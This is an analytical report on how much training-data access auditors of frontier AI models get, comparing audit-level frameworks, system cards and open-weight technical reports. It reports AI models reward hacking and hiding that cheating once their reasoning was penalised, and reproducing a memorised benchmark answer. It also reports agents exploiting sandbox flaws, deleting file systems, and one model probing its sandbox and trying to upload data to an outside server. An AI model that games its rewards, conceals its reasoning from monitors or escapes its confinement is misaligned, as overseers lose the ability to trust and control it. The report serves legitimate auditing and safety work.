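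The most important step for training data is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, where the auditor first sees some of it. Brundage and colleagues list "subsets of training data" among the records about the organisation, next to governance decisions and past incidents. The entry does not specify how large the subsets should be, who should choose them or whether they should include alignment data, so a company could satisfy it with an extract from its best-documented dataset. The choice of subsets matters because at AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

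For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards against selective disclosure, such as drawing logs at random. There seems little reason to reserve random sampling for those levels, because a random sample exposes little more of a company's data than one of the same size that the company picked, and it is far better evidence. Brundage and colleagues also say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

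They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026, given some investment. They described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at that time, and gave early 2027 and late 2027, respectively, as the earliest plausible dates.

AAL-2 now looks possible, but its scope is contested. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for this access. OpenAI then invited Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, to spend four months inside the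 company. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Four months would be long enough for AAL-2, but a scope that narrow would not be enough.

Companies and evaluators also disagree about publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish.

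### What an auditor could conclude from each level

An example with invented numbers shows what the disclosure levels are worth. Suppose a developer collects a pretraining corpus of N = 10 trillion tokens, and a fraction f = 0.01 percent of it is dual-use biology. That is one billion tokens. A filter removes a share r = 95 percent of them, which leaves

N × f × (1 − r) = 10 trillion × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 50 million tokens

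If a scientific paper runs to 5,000 tokens, the model still trains on the equivalent of 10,000 papers.

With minimal disclosure, an auditor would learn that the corpus included some dual-use biology and that the developer excluded certain topics and sources. The disclosure would be the same whether 50 million tokens of that biology remained or the full billion. The auditor would have a reason to test the model's knowledge of biology, but could not conclude that the model lacks such knowledge.

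With substantial disclosure, the auditor would get the figure of 50 million. That is 0.0005 percent of the corpus, which sounds negligible but amounts to 10,000 papers. The absolute amount is probably a better guide than the percentage to what the model learned, as it was in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, though a trigger for gibberish is much simpler to learn than virology. The auditor should conclude that the model may well know some dangerous biology, and test a helpful-only version.

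The breakdown by language would also help. Suppose the filter removes 98 percent of the 900 million dual-use tokens in English but only 68 percent of the 100 million in other languages. The overall removal rate is still 95 percent, but 32 million of the 50 million remaining tokens are in other languages, so an auditor who tested only in English might miss most of what the model had learned.

Suppose the filter's true removal rate is 80 percent and the developer has overestimated it. The corpus then retains 200 million tokens, or 40,000 papers. An auditor with minimal disclosure would notice no difference, because the developer never gave a figure. An auditor with substantial disclosure would be worse off in one respect, because the audit would rest on a precise number that was wrong by a factor of four, and nothing in the disclosure would reveal the error.

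Comprehensive disclosure could reveal that the filter removed less than claimed, if the auditor used the access well. The best approach would be to query the corpus from before filtering, pick 200 dual-use papers and count how many survived. A filter that removed 95 percent would leave about 10 of them, and one that removed 80 percent would leave about 40, which is a large enough difference to tell the two apart. Papers that an auditor can easily find are probably also easy for a filter to catch, however, so the true removal rate could be lower than the test suggests. Reading a random sample of the filtered corpus would not work. If all documents were about the same length, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of containing any dual-use biology at the claimed removal rate and about an 18 percent chance at the true one, so the auditor would probably find nothing either way.

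To do this check, an auditor needs to be able to query both the unfiltered and the filtered data. Charnock and colleagues list "controlled querying of datasets" but don't say which versions it should cover. An AAL-2 auditor whose subset came only from the filtered corpus could not do the check.

### Weaknesses of the two scales

Both scales rest on expert judgement. Charnock and colleagues drew on earlier research, published evaluation reports and discussions with experts, and Brundage and colleagues drew on practice in fields such as finance and aviation. The overlap between the scales is weaker support than it looks, because Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and Aidan Homewood co-wrote both papers. Several of the 48 people who wrote the Brundage paper work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they know the work well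 but stand to gain from more of it. Charnock and colleagues call their levels a starting point that will need updating, and Brundage and colleagues decline to say exactly which companies need which level.

The choice of items is a more serious problem for alignment. All three of the substantial items concern dual-use data, which affects what a model is able to do but doesn't show what training rewarded. Even the comprehensive list for training data leaves out reward models, practice tasks and the scores that a model's attempts received. The nearest item, listed under safety mitigations, is the set of techniques a developer uses to keep the chain of thought faithful to the model's actual reasoning. However, Charnock and colleagues set out to cover only dangerous capabilities, as their paper's title indicates.

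The AALs cover more, including models that pursue the wrong goal or exploit flaws in how developers score them. The samples of training logs at AAL-2 could include scored rollouts, and an auditor would do well to ask for them. But a company could instead supply logs of processor use and error rates, which would be almost useless for finding out what behaviour it had rewarded.

Neither scale measures how much any item improves an audit. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the general problem in its title. As a result, Charnock and colleagues group together items that take very different amounts of work to provide. A company can easily disclose which model wrote its synthetic data and with what instructions, and this would have helped with subliminal learning. But the scale includes methods of generating synthetic data only at the comprehensive level, alongside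 controlled querying, which takes far more work to provide. A company that stopped at the substantial level would withhold both. Charnock and colleagues would probably reply that companies can choose different levels for different items. An auditor negotiating with a developer should use the scale that way and ask first for the items that are easiest to provide.

It is also unclear whether one kind of access can make up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues say that different kinds do not appear to be substitutes. For example, they say a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) would be very hard to detect with black-box access, even if the evaluator had the full dataset. But they also suggest that richer information could partly make up for a short evaluation. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support both views, since extra queries could replace deeper access in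 some audit tasks but not in others.

The same method could measure the value of training data to auditors. The researcher must be able to grant or withhold every level of access, so a fully open model such as Olmo 3 would be the natural choice. One team of auditors could receive a minimal description of the data, another the substantial figures, and a third the data itself. The researcher could then compare what the teams found.

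### A checklist of data items

Until someone runs that experiment, an auditor can take most of a working list from the two scales. The list below adds three items that neither scale includes: contamination, rewards and reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are the automatically graded tasks on which a model practises. The Code's glossary does mention contamination, giving keeping test data out of training as one sign of a valid evaluation. For every item, it also matters whether the developer merely states it, shows a sample or lets the auditor search the records.

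| Data item | Place in the two scales |
|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining sources and topics, both included and excluded | Minimal |
| 2. Amount of dual-use data before and after filtering, and how the developer measured the filter's removal rate | Substantial, except for the measurement |
| 3. Makeup of the data by category, language and real or synthetic origin | Comprehensive |
| 4. Steps to keep test questions out of the training data | Neither |
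| 5. Which models wrote synthetic data, and with what instructions | Comprehensive, as "generation methods" |
| 6. Fine-tuning examples, including those for safety training | Comprehensive; perhaps among the subsets at AAL-2 |
| 7. Preference data: who or what chose the better answers, and by what criteria | Neither, apart from the use of human contractors |
| 8. RL environments: the tasks, the share of each kind and the graders | Neither |
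| 9. Rewards: what graders and reward models favoured or penalised, and whether they saw the chain of thought | Neither |
| 10. Scored rollouts, with any known cases of reward hacking | Perhaps among the training logs at AAL-2 |
| 11. Checkpoints from different stages of training | AL1 and AAL-1 |

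## What closed developers publish in system cards

An auditor filling in this checklist without the developer's help will usually start with the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, testing and safeguards. (Developers also publish separate statements to comply with laws in California and the European Union.) Most of a card covers tests of the finished model. According to its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training and 27 pages on how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, and its "Model Training" section takes up about one page.

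### The data sections compared with the checklist

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training data in about 100 words. OpenAI writes that the models trained on "diverse datasets" from the public internet, third parties, users, human trainers and researchers. It filters the data to maintain quality and reduce personal information, and it uses classifiers to screen for harmful content such as sexual material involving minors. A second paragraph explains that reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning to think before they answer.

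In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* repeated the sentence about sources for GPT-5.2. In March 2026, its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* repeated nearly the whole passage. Apart from changing the model names, OpenAI dropped a mention of its Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text, and said its classifiers helped "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content, rather than "prevent" it. The new wording is probably more accurate, but an auditor still can't tell how much harmful content remained. GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model that OpenAI released with safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI had added data about hacking, but can't determine this from the passage.

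OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still has a section called "Model Data and Training". The GPT-6 Astra card also has about a page on "Alignment Values Training", a topic that the data sections of the GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 cards do not separate from the rest of training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, since followed by newer models, is somewhat more specific. It lists public web data up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data generated at Anthropic. It also states that Anthropic's web crawler follows website owners' instructions and avoids pages that require a login. The crawler details matter to website owners but help little with safety. On alignment data, the card names reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, and mentions crowd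 workers who choose between answers. It does not state how often people and models each judged answers, or what criteria they used.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, an older document, is similarly general. It calls the pretraining dataset "a large-scale, diverse collection of data" across many domains and kinds of media, which would describe the data behind almost any large model.

The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic cards with the checklist. It includes relevant passages from outside the data sections.

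| Data item | GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining sources and topics | Broad kinds of source; no topics | Broad kinds of source and a cut-off date; no topics |
| 2. Dual-use data before and after filtering | Classifiers for harmful content; no amounts | "Classification", unexplained; no amounts |
| 3. Makeup of the data | Not in the data section | Not in the data section |
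| 4. Keeping test questions out | Origin of the GPT-5.4 prompt-injection tests | Three filters, manual checks and known failures |
| 5. Synthetic data | Not in the data section | Some data generated at Anthropic; no models or instructions |
| 6. Fine-tuning examples | Not in the data section | Not in the data section |
| 7. Preference data | Not in the data section | Both people and AI gave feedback; no criteria |
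| 8. RL environments | Three kinds of impossible task, for GPT-5 | Not in the data section |
| 9. Rewards | Scores for sycophancy and for admitting failure, for GPT-5 | A statement that Anthropic does not train on the chain of thought |
| 10. Scored rollouts | Not in the data section | A section on reward hacking and Anthropic's own review of training data |
| 11. Checkpoints | Not in the data section | Anthropic tested several itself, including helpful-only ones |

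Both companies name types of sources for their pretraining data but give no quantities. Their disclosures about alignment data are more uneven, but in places much more useful.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card is the best example of a developer describing the rewards it used in training. To reduce sycophancy, OpenAI scored the model's responses to realistic conversations for flattery and used the score as a reward signal. To reduce deception, it gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not finish them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove. In others, OpenAI had disabled a tool or removed something the user's question depended on, such as an image.

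This makes it easier to interpret the test results. With a broken browsing tool, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive responses 11 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the older o3. With images missing, the figures were 9 and 87 percent. Both tests closely resemble the practice tasks. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44 percent with o3 to 53 percent with GPT-5. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the improvement was narrower than the first two tests alone would indicate. OpenAI does not report how many impossible tasks it used, or whether the graders saw the model's reasoning.

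The most useful alignment data to request may differ between developers. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* finds that supervised fine-tuning has a large influence on the safety of Google's Gemini models. An auditor of Gemini should therefore probably start with the fine-tuning examples (item 6 on the list).

### The ARC-AGI-1 correction

ARC-AGI-1 is a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. A model sees two or three examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

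In the first version of the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic stated that it had trained only on the public training set. On 24 November 2025 it corrected this. It had in fact trained on a reshuffled split made from both the public training puzzles and the public test puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. (Anthropic adds that all its reported numbers came from the semi-private set. This is hard to square with the original chart, so it presumably means the numbers in the corrected version.)

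Anyone who read the first version would have taken the chart as evidence about puzzles that were new to the model. But the model had probably practised on some of them. If c is the share of test puzzles that were in the training data, m is the model's success rate on those and p is its success rate on new ones, the score is

s = cm + (1 − c)p

Suppose a model solves 77.5 percent of the puzzles in a benchmark. If none of the puzzles were in its training data, its success rate on unseen puzzles is also 77.5 percent. If half of them were and it solved 95 percent of those, its success rate on unseen puzzles is only 60 percent. An outsider who sees only the overall score cannot work out the success rate on unseen puzzles without knowing what share of the puzzles was in the training data.

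The semi-private scores avoid this problem, but they show how well the model solves new puzzles of a kind it has practised. Comparing it with a model that had no such practice would still be unfair.

Even a developer with the whole corpus can struggle to find contamination. Anthropic describes using three filters, after which its staff searched the data by hand. The filters removed documents that contained at least five exact matches to a benchmark's question-and-answer pairs, documents that shared more than 40 percent of their 20-token runs with a test, and documents that contained canary strings, which are arbitrary character sequences that some benchmark authors include to mark text that developers should not train on.

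Questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, still got into the training data. The answer to one of them is m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. The model counted correctly until it subtracted 1 for the empty set, which its formula had already excluded, and so got the wrong fraction, 27,903/32,768. It then wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The true sum is 60,671, but 237 is the right answer to the question, so the model had evidently memorised it. Anthropic investigated and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data.

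The published thresholds help explain how this happened. A web page about a single competition problem passes the first filter because it contains fewer than five matches. Changing one token in every 20 evades the second filter, because no 20-token run survives intact. The filter that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 looks for eight-token runs. About 60 percent of those would survive the same edit, which is enough for the filter to remove the text. An auditor cannot do this kind of analysis from OpenAI's phrase "rigorous filtering."

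An auditor who could only query the model would have seen a correct answer. If the model had made no mistake in its reasoning, the chain of thought would have looked normal too. The auditor could write new questions and compare the scores, but a lower score might only mean that the new questions were harder.

Safety tests have the same problem. The GPT-5.4 card reports results on two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. OpenAI discloses that it took both tests from the same data it used for training, so they do not show whether the model can resist new attacks. Without that one-sentence disclosure, a reader would probably have concluded much more from the scores. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described three prompt-injection tests without saying whether they overlapped with the training data.

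### Penalties on written reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" made it hide its intentions but did not stop most of the misbehaviour. Developers can also apply such a penalty accidentally. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

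*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from the safety report. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent, while features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking rose by 26 percent. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

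Suppose the model produced 100 reward hacks at the start and the 26 percent rise reflects their true number. It would have mentioned 89 of the 100 at the start and 80 of 126 by the end. The number it did not mention would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth. On these assumptions, the 61 percent fall is a fall in the use of certain words, not in the number of hacks the model mentioned.

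A tester with only the final model could easily misread this as an improvement, because the model's reasoning contained far fewer signs of cheating than an earlier version's. The tester could discover that the model was cheating more by examining its solutions, but this is slower and requires knowing what a cheat looks like for each task. Google could instead tell the tester that the grader had seen the reasoning.

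The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its cheating. Dragan and Popa present it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar mistakes with models they released. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, collects Anthropic's disclosures. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) A technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8 percent of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed Opus 4's reasoning,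 apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood suggests that reading 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. The sampling formula from the experiments on data gives a more than 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one affected episode in 100 if 8 percent are affected, but only about a 1 percent chance if 0.01 percent are. An outside auditor with access to the samples could do the same check in an afternoon.

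In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later scanned its past training runs and found that some graders had received the reasoning. Redwood's staff know this subject well, but they had no way to detect this from outside OpenAI.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings, and Redwood published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that accidentally saw the model's reasoning scored 1.5 percent of attempts. OpenAI argued that this probably did no serious damage, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores. It also pointed to tests of how well a monitor could follow the model's reasoning, which gave fairly constant results during the affected training.

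The reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern. But the evidence could not rule out a rarer effect. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts and the grader marked down only those, that would be 15 attempts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might then learn not to mention such wishes without any change in its test results. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that training had suppressed evidence of this kind.

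The GPT-5.4 card shows how such an omission affects what readers can conclude. Its chapter on reasoning, which OpenAI updated in April 2026, reports that GPT-5.4's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5's. OpenAI attributed much of the decline on two groups of tests to flaws in the tests. That may well be correct, but the chapter does not mention that a grader had seen some of the reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI did not yet know. Readers therefore had no reason to consider whether the grader's access contributed to the decline.

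### Specifications and constitutions as evidence about alignment data

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are relevant mainly to items 7 and 9 of the checklist, because they describe the behaviour that each company wants its graders to favour. The constitution is better evidence about the data, since Claude uses it to write and rank training examples. But neither document gives the number of examples for any rule, the instructions to graders or the size of the rewards.

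Cases of accidental training on the chain of thought show why a developer's stated intentions are weak evidence of what it did. On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its Opus 4.5 card clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Redwood does not list Opus 4.5 among the affected models, so the statement may be true. But Anthropic's errors with Opus 4.6 happened despite that practice. An auditor should treat such a statement as a description of policy unless the developer also explains how it checked that the policy was followed.

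Specifications are more useful as a guide to what an auditor should request. For each important rule, the auditor could ask which examples and practice tasks taught it, and which grader rewarded it. OpenAI's description of its sycophancy training includes some of this information. A model may still follow a rule that had no examples or grader, because models generalise, but the auditor should test that rule more thoroughly than the others.

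### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers give several reasons for publishing so little, and some reasons apply to only a few items on the checklist.

The case for commercial secrecy is strongest for the makeup of the data and the scale of training, which competitors could copy. Redwood's reviewer considered the scale of OpenAI's reinforcement learning the most important fact missing from its account. If the training was large enough, even a tiny affected share could exceed the amounts that most published experiments have tested. OpenAI left the figure out because it is commercially sensitive. But the reviewer also suggested a measure that would not reveal the scale:

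average difference between the scores of graders that see the reasoning and graders that do not ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

A value near zero would mean that the reasoning had little influence on the rewards. OpenAI also updated its published account to answer the reviewer's most important questions, so much of the missing information was evidently not too sensitive to share.

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold working attacks and the details of defences against them. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says it left out some of its protections against prompt injection because attackers could adapt to them. That risk does not justify withholding whether a test came from the training data, since an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing it. OpenAI published this information for GPT-5.4.

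Privacy is a serious concern for alignment data in particular, because both companies train partly on material from their users. Developers can't publish raw conversations for this reason, but they could still publish how many they used, what the conversations were about and how graders scored them. An auditor could also read a sample under a confidentiality agreement after the developer had removed identifying details.

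Lawsuits give developers a strong motive to be vague about where pretraining text came from, though they have little incentive to say so openly. Copyright holders have sued several developers over training data, and a detailed list of sources could help the next claimant. Even a confidential disclosure to an auditor might have to be produced in court. This legal risk has little to do with what a reward model scores highly or whether a grader could see the chain of thought. A developer could therefore stay vague about its pretraining sources and still disclose most of the alignment items, which an auditor most needs to interpret a model's behaviour.

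## What open-weight developers publish, and how it compares

Technical reports for open-weight models describe training at much greater length than system cards do, but most of that description covers architecture and computing infrastructure. The data sections omit many of the same items that closed developers omit, even though commercial secrecy might seem a weaker reason to withhold them once competitors have the finished model.

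### DeepSeek's technical reports

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that releases the weights of its models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that the company put into service in September 2026. DeepSeek made no new changes to its post-training algorithms and credits essentially all the gains at that stage to better data and practice tasks, but it has not released the data. The table compares this report and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers the previous generation, with the checklist.

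| Data item | What DeepSeek describes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining sources and topics | Web pages, PDFs, scientific papers, public code, and images with their captions | Names of websites; excluded topics |
| 2. Dual-use data before and after filtering | Nothing in the data sections | Any filter for dangerous material, and any amounts |
| 3. Makeup of the data | 45 trillion tokens, with seven text-only tokens for each multimodal one | Shares by language, subject, and real or synthetic origin |
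| 4. Keeping test questions out | Steps to stop the model cheating during coding tests | Any search of the training data for test questions |
| 5. Synthetic data | Its own models build practice tasks; more than 40 teacher models train the final one | The teachers' identities; the instructions |
| 6. Fine-tuning examples | The existence of the stage | Number, subjects and examples, including any for safety |
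| 7. Preference data | For V4, written criteria and a small set of human annotations | The criteria; who the annotators were |
| 8. RL environments | Where the tasks came from and how DeepSeek checked them | The tasks, their number and the share of each kind |
| 9. Rewards | A formula for penalising long reasoning; rewards for teamwork and speed | Whether graders read the reasoning |
| 10. Scored rollouts | Examples of reward hacking | Rollouts; how often hacks succeeded |
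| 11. Checkpoints | Downloadable weights | Checkpoints from the course of each stage |

The ratio in item 3 works out to about 39.4 trillion text-only tokens and 5.6 trillion multimodal tokens. DeepSeek describes its filters in some detail, but all of them are meant to improve data quality. They remove duplicates, poor machine translations, automatically generated pages and the output of weaker models.

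An auditor would want to know about dual-use data because V4.1-Flash is much better at hacking than the smaller V4 model that preceded it. Its score rose from 76.7 to 88.1 percent on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and from 1.8 to 15.3 percent on ExploitGym. DeepSeek calls this a new state of the art among open-source models and encourages responsible use. The gain could have come from material about hacking or from better coding in general, and the report doesn't include enough information to tell which.

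Neither report's account of post-training mentions teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek may well do this, but a reader can't learn how it does so or which subjects the refusals cover.

The reports are more informative about rewards. Users of V4.1-Flash can set how much effort it puts into reasoning, from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a penalty for length to each attempt's reward:

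penalty = −min{C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L_norm}, where k(b) = k₀ exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the written reasoning, L_norm is a reference length, and C_max caps the penalty. The coefficient k(b) shrinks as the effort level b rises above b_min, the lowest level used in training. The constants k₀ and τ set the size of the penalty and how fast it shrinks. Training compares each attempt only with others at the same effort level, so the shorter of two equally successful attempts gets the higher reward.

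DeepSeek has therefore answered part of the third audit question by disclosing that it graded the written reasoning, at least for length. A length penalty is much less worrying than Google's accidental penalty on reasoning about shortcuts, but it could still teach a model to drop remarks that don't help it finish the task, such as "this would be cheating." An outsider could test this by running the same tasks at effort levels 25 and 100 and comparing how often the model mentions a shortcut it took. They would need the weights to do so, and would have little reason to run the test without knowing about the penalty.

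For tasks that a program cannot check, DeepSeek used V4 itself to grade attempts against written criteria. Anyone who downloads V4 gets a later version of the grader, but not the criteria. DeepSeek writes that the grader evaluated the model's "trajectories", a term that may or may not include the model's reasoning.

DeepSeek is unusually frank about reward hacking. It reports that agents often tried to cheat during training. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the systems that confined them, and others got answers from a server that distributes software packages. Agents also deleted essential programs and whole file systems. In response, DeepSeek tightened its restrictions and counted a crashed environment as a failed attempt. It does not report how many hacks earned a reward before it blocked them, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

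The last stage of training complicates the audit further. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a teacher model. With N teachers, training minimises

L = Σ wᵢ D_KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ), summed from i = 1 to N

D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives to that teacher. V4 had more than ten teachers and V4.1-Flash more than 40, each a specialist in some field. Much of what the final model does may therefore come from rewards its teachers received in their own training. To answer the third audit question fully, an auditor would need the records of all those training runs. DeepSeek could make a good start by providing a one-page list of the teachers and their wᵢ values.

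### Alibaba and OpenAI

Alibaba has become less open with its strongest models. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covers the release of a Qwen4 model with 35 billion weights that anyone can download, modify and use commercially. Alibaba has not released the weights of the far larger Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba's descriptions of training data are brief. Alibaba said it trained Qwen3.5 on "trillions of vision-language tokens" across multilingual text, images, videos, science and reasoning data. The 2025 technical report for Qwen3 was more specific, giving a total of about 36 trillion tokens and stating that the main reinforcement learning stage for reasoning used 3,995 problems. Alibaba did not release the problems, although a set that small would have been easy to publish.

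Alibaba's most useful statement about dual-use data concerns its closed model, Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company kept training data for defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Defence and attack are hard to separate because both start with finding a flaw. Alibaba's statement also doesn't give the amounts of data involved. An auditor should ask whether the same filter applied to the open Qwen4 model, which users can retrain however they like.

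OpenAI keeps its main models closed, but in August 2025 it released the weights of two gpt-oss models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The gpt-oss model card describes the pretraining data in a few sentences, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI filtered the data for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. It did not publish how much those filters removed or missed.

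OpenAI also stated that it had put no direct pressure on the models' chain of thought during training. DeepSeek's two reports contain no comparable statement in their accounts of post-training. An auditor would learn more about biological risk from OpenAI, but DeepSeek describes how it built its practice tasks much more fully than OpenAI does.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

An outsider with a model's weights can test it without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot withdraw access or quietly change the model between tests. Other researchers can repeat the tests on the same version. This is a large advantage over testing a closed model, even for an auditor who only wants to ask the model questions.

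In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published such a test in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. The company had been running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a Microsoft benchmark of security work, in a sandbox with no outside connection. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious code that a computer downloads and then runs (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were available, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing.

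Cohere said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file, but the sandbox blocked it. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and Alibaba had not replied to journalists a day later. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) adds that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and that a second run of the same prompt went normally. Outside researchers thought a quirk of training was a more likely explanation than espionage.

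Cohere sells competing models and stands to gain from doubts about Chinese ones. Sceptics can check its account because the weights are public, but failing to reproduce the behaviour would prove little. At a rate of one in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

A tester could reproduce the upload many times and still not know its cause. One plausible explanation is that Alibaba trained the model on tasks or recorded work sessions that used this server. DeepSeek builds practice tasks from its employees' sessions, so it would not be surprising if Alibaba did something similar. An auditor with the alignment data could search it for the server's address and probably find out within a day which explanation is right. Without the data, both explanations remain possible, and they have very different implications for the model's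 roughly three million downloads.

程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to assess a version of V4-Pro. An evaluator working with a developer could in principle obtain training records as well as weights. But the developer chooses the evaluator and can influence the assessment's scope, as in OpenAI's dispute with Apollo.

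White-box access also allows stronger tests, such as the lie detection that Goyal and colleagues measured. But the size of the strongest models limits who can run them. V4.1-Flash has 748 billion weights in total, which take up hundreds of gigabytes even when compressed, and retraining it would need far more memory than running it. A university group could study the open Qwen4 model much more cheaply.

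For the first audit question, an outsider can look for signs that a model has memorised a test. They can give the model the first half of a test question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also compare the probability the model assigns to the original wording with the probability it assigns to a reworded version. A large gap suggests contamination, but a small one does not rule it out, because the model may have trained on paraphrases. Anthropic found reworded AIME questions only by searching its data.

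Some developers also release the base model. If the base model already has a habit, pretraining or midtraining probably caused it. If only the final model has it, the alignment data probably caused it. Comparing the two models narrows the search to a stage, but a stage can contain millions of examples. OpenAI did not release base versions of gpt-oss, so outsiders cannot make this comparison for those models.

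Fine-tuning reveals the most about the second question, because an auditor can train away a model's refusals and then test its knowledge. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Anyone who wants to misuse the model can also fine-tune it.

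### Filtering data for a model that anyone can change

A closed developer can put filters around its model, watch for misuse and ban accounts. Downloaded weights come with none of these protections. DeepSeek acknowledged this in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026, which requires testing open models without the safeguards of its online service.

The policy sorts models into three levels for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model below the strongest existing open-weight model can be released after ordinary tests. One that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, and one that matches the best models, open or closed, needs a documented safety margin. By this standard, V4.1-Flash would probably have needed further analysis for cyberattacks, given DeepSeek's claim to a new state of the art. The threshold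 for further analysis rises whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, so the policy's status is unclear.

The levels depend on what a model can do in tests, not on what it was trained on. For an open-weight model, though, keeping harmful knowledge out of the training data may be the most durable protection, because an attacker can remove refusals with further training but would have to supply any knowledge the model never had.

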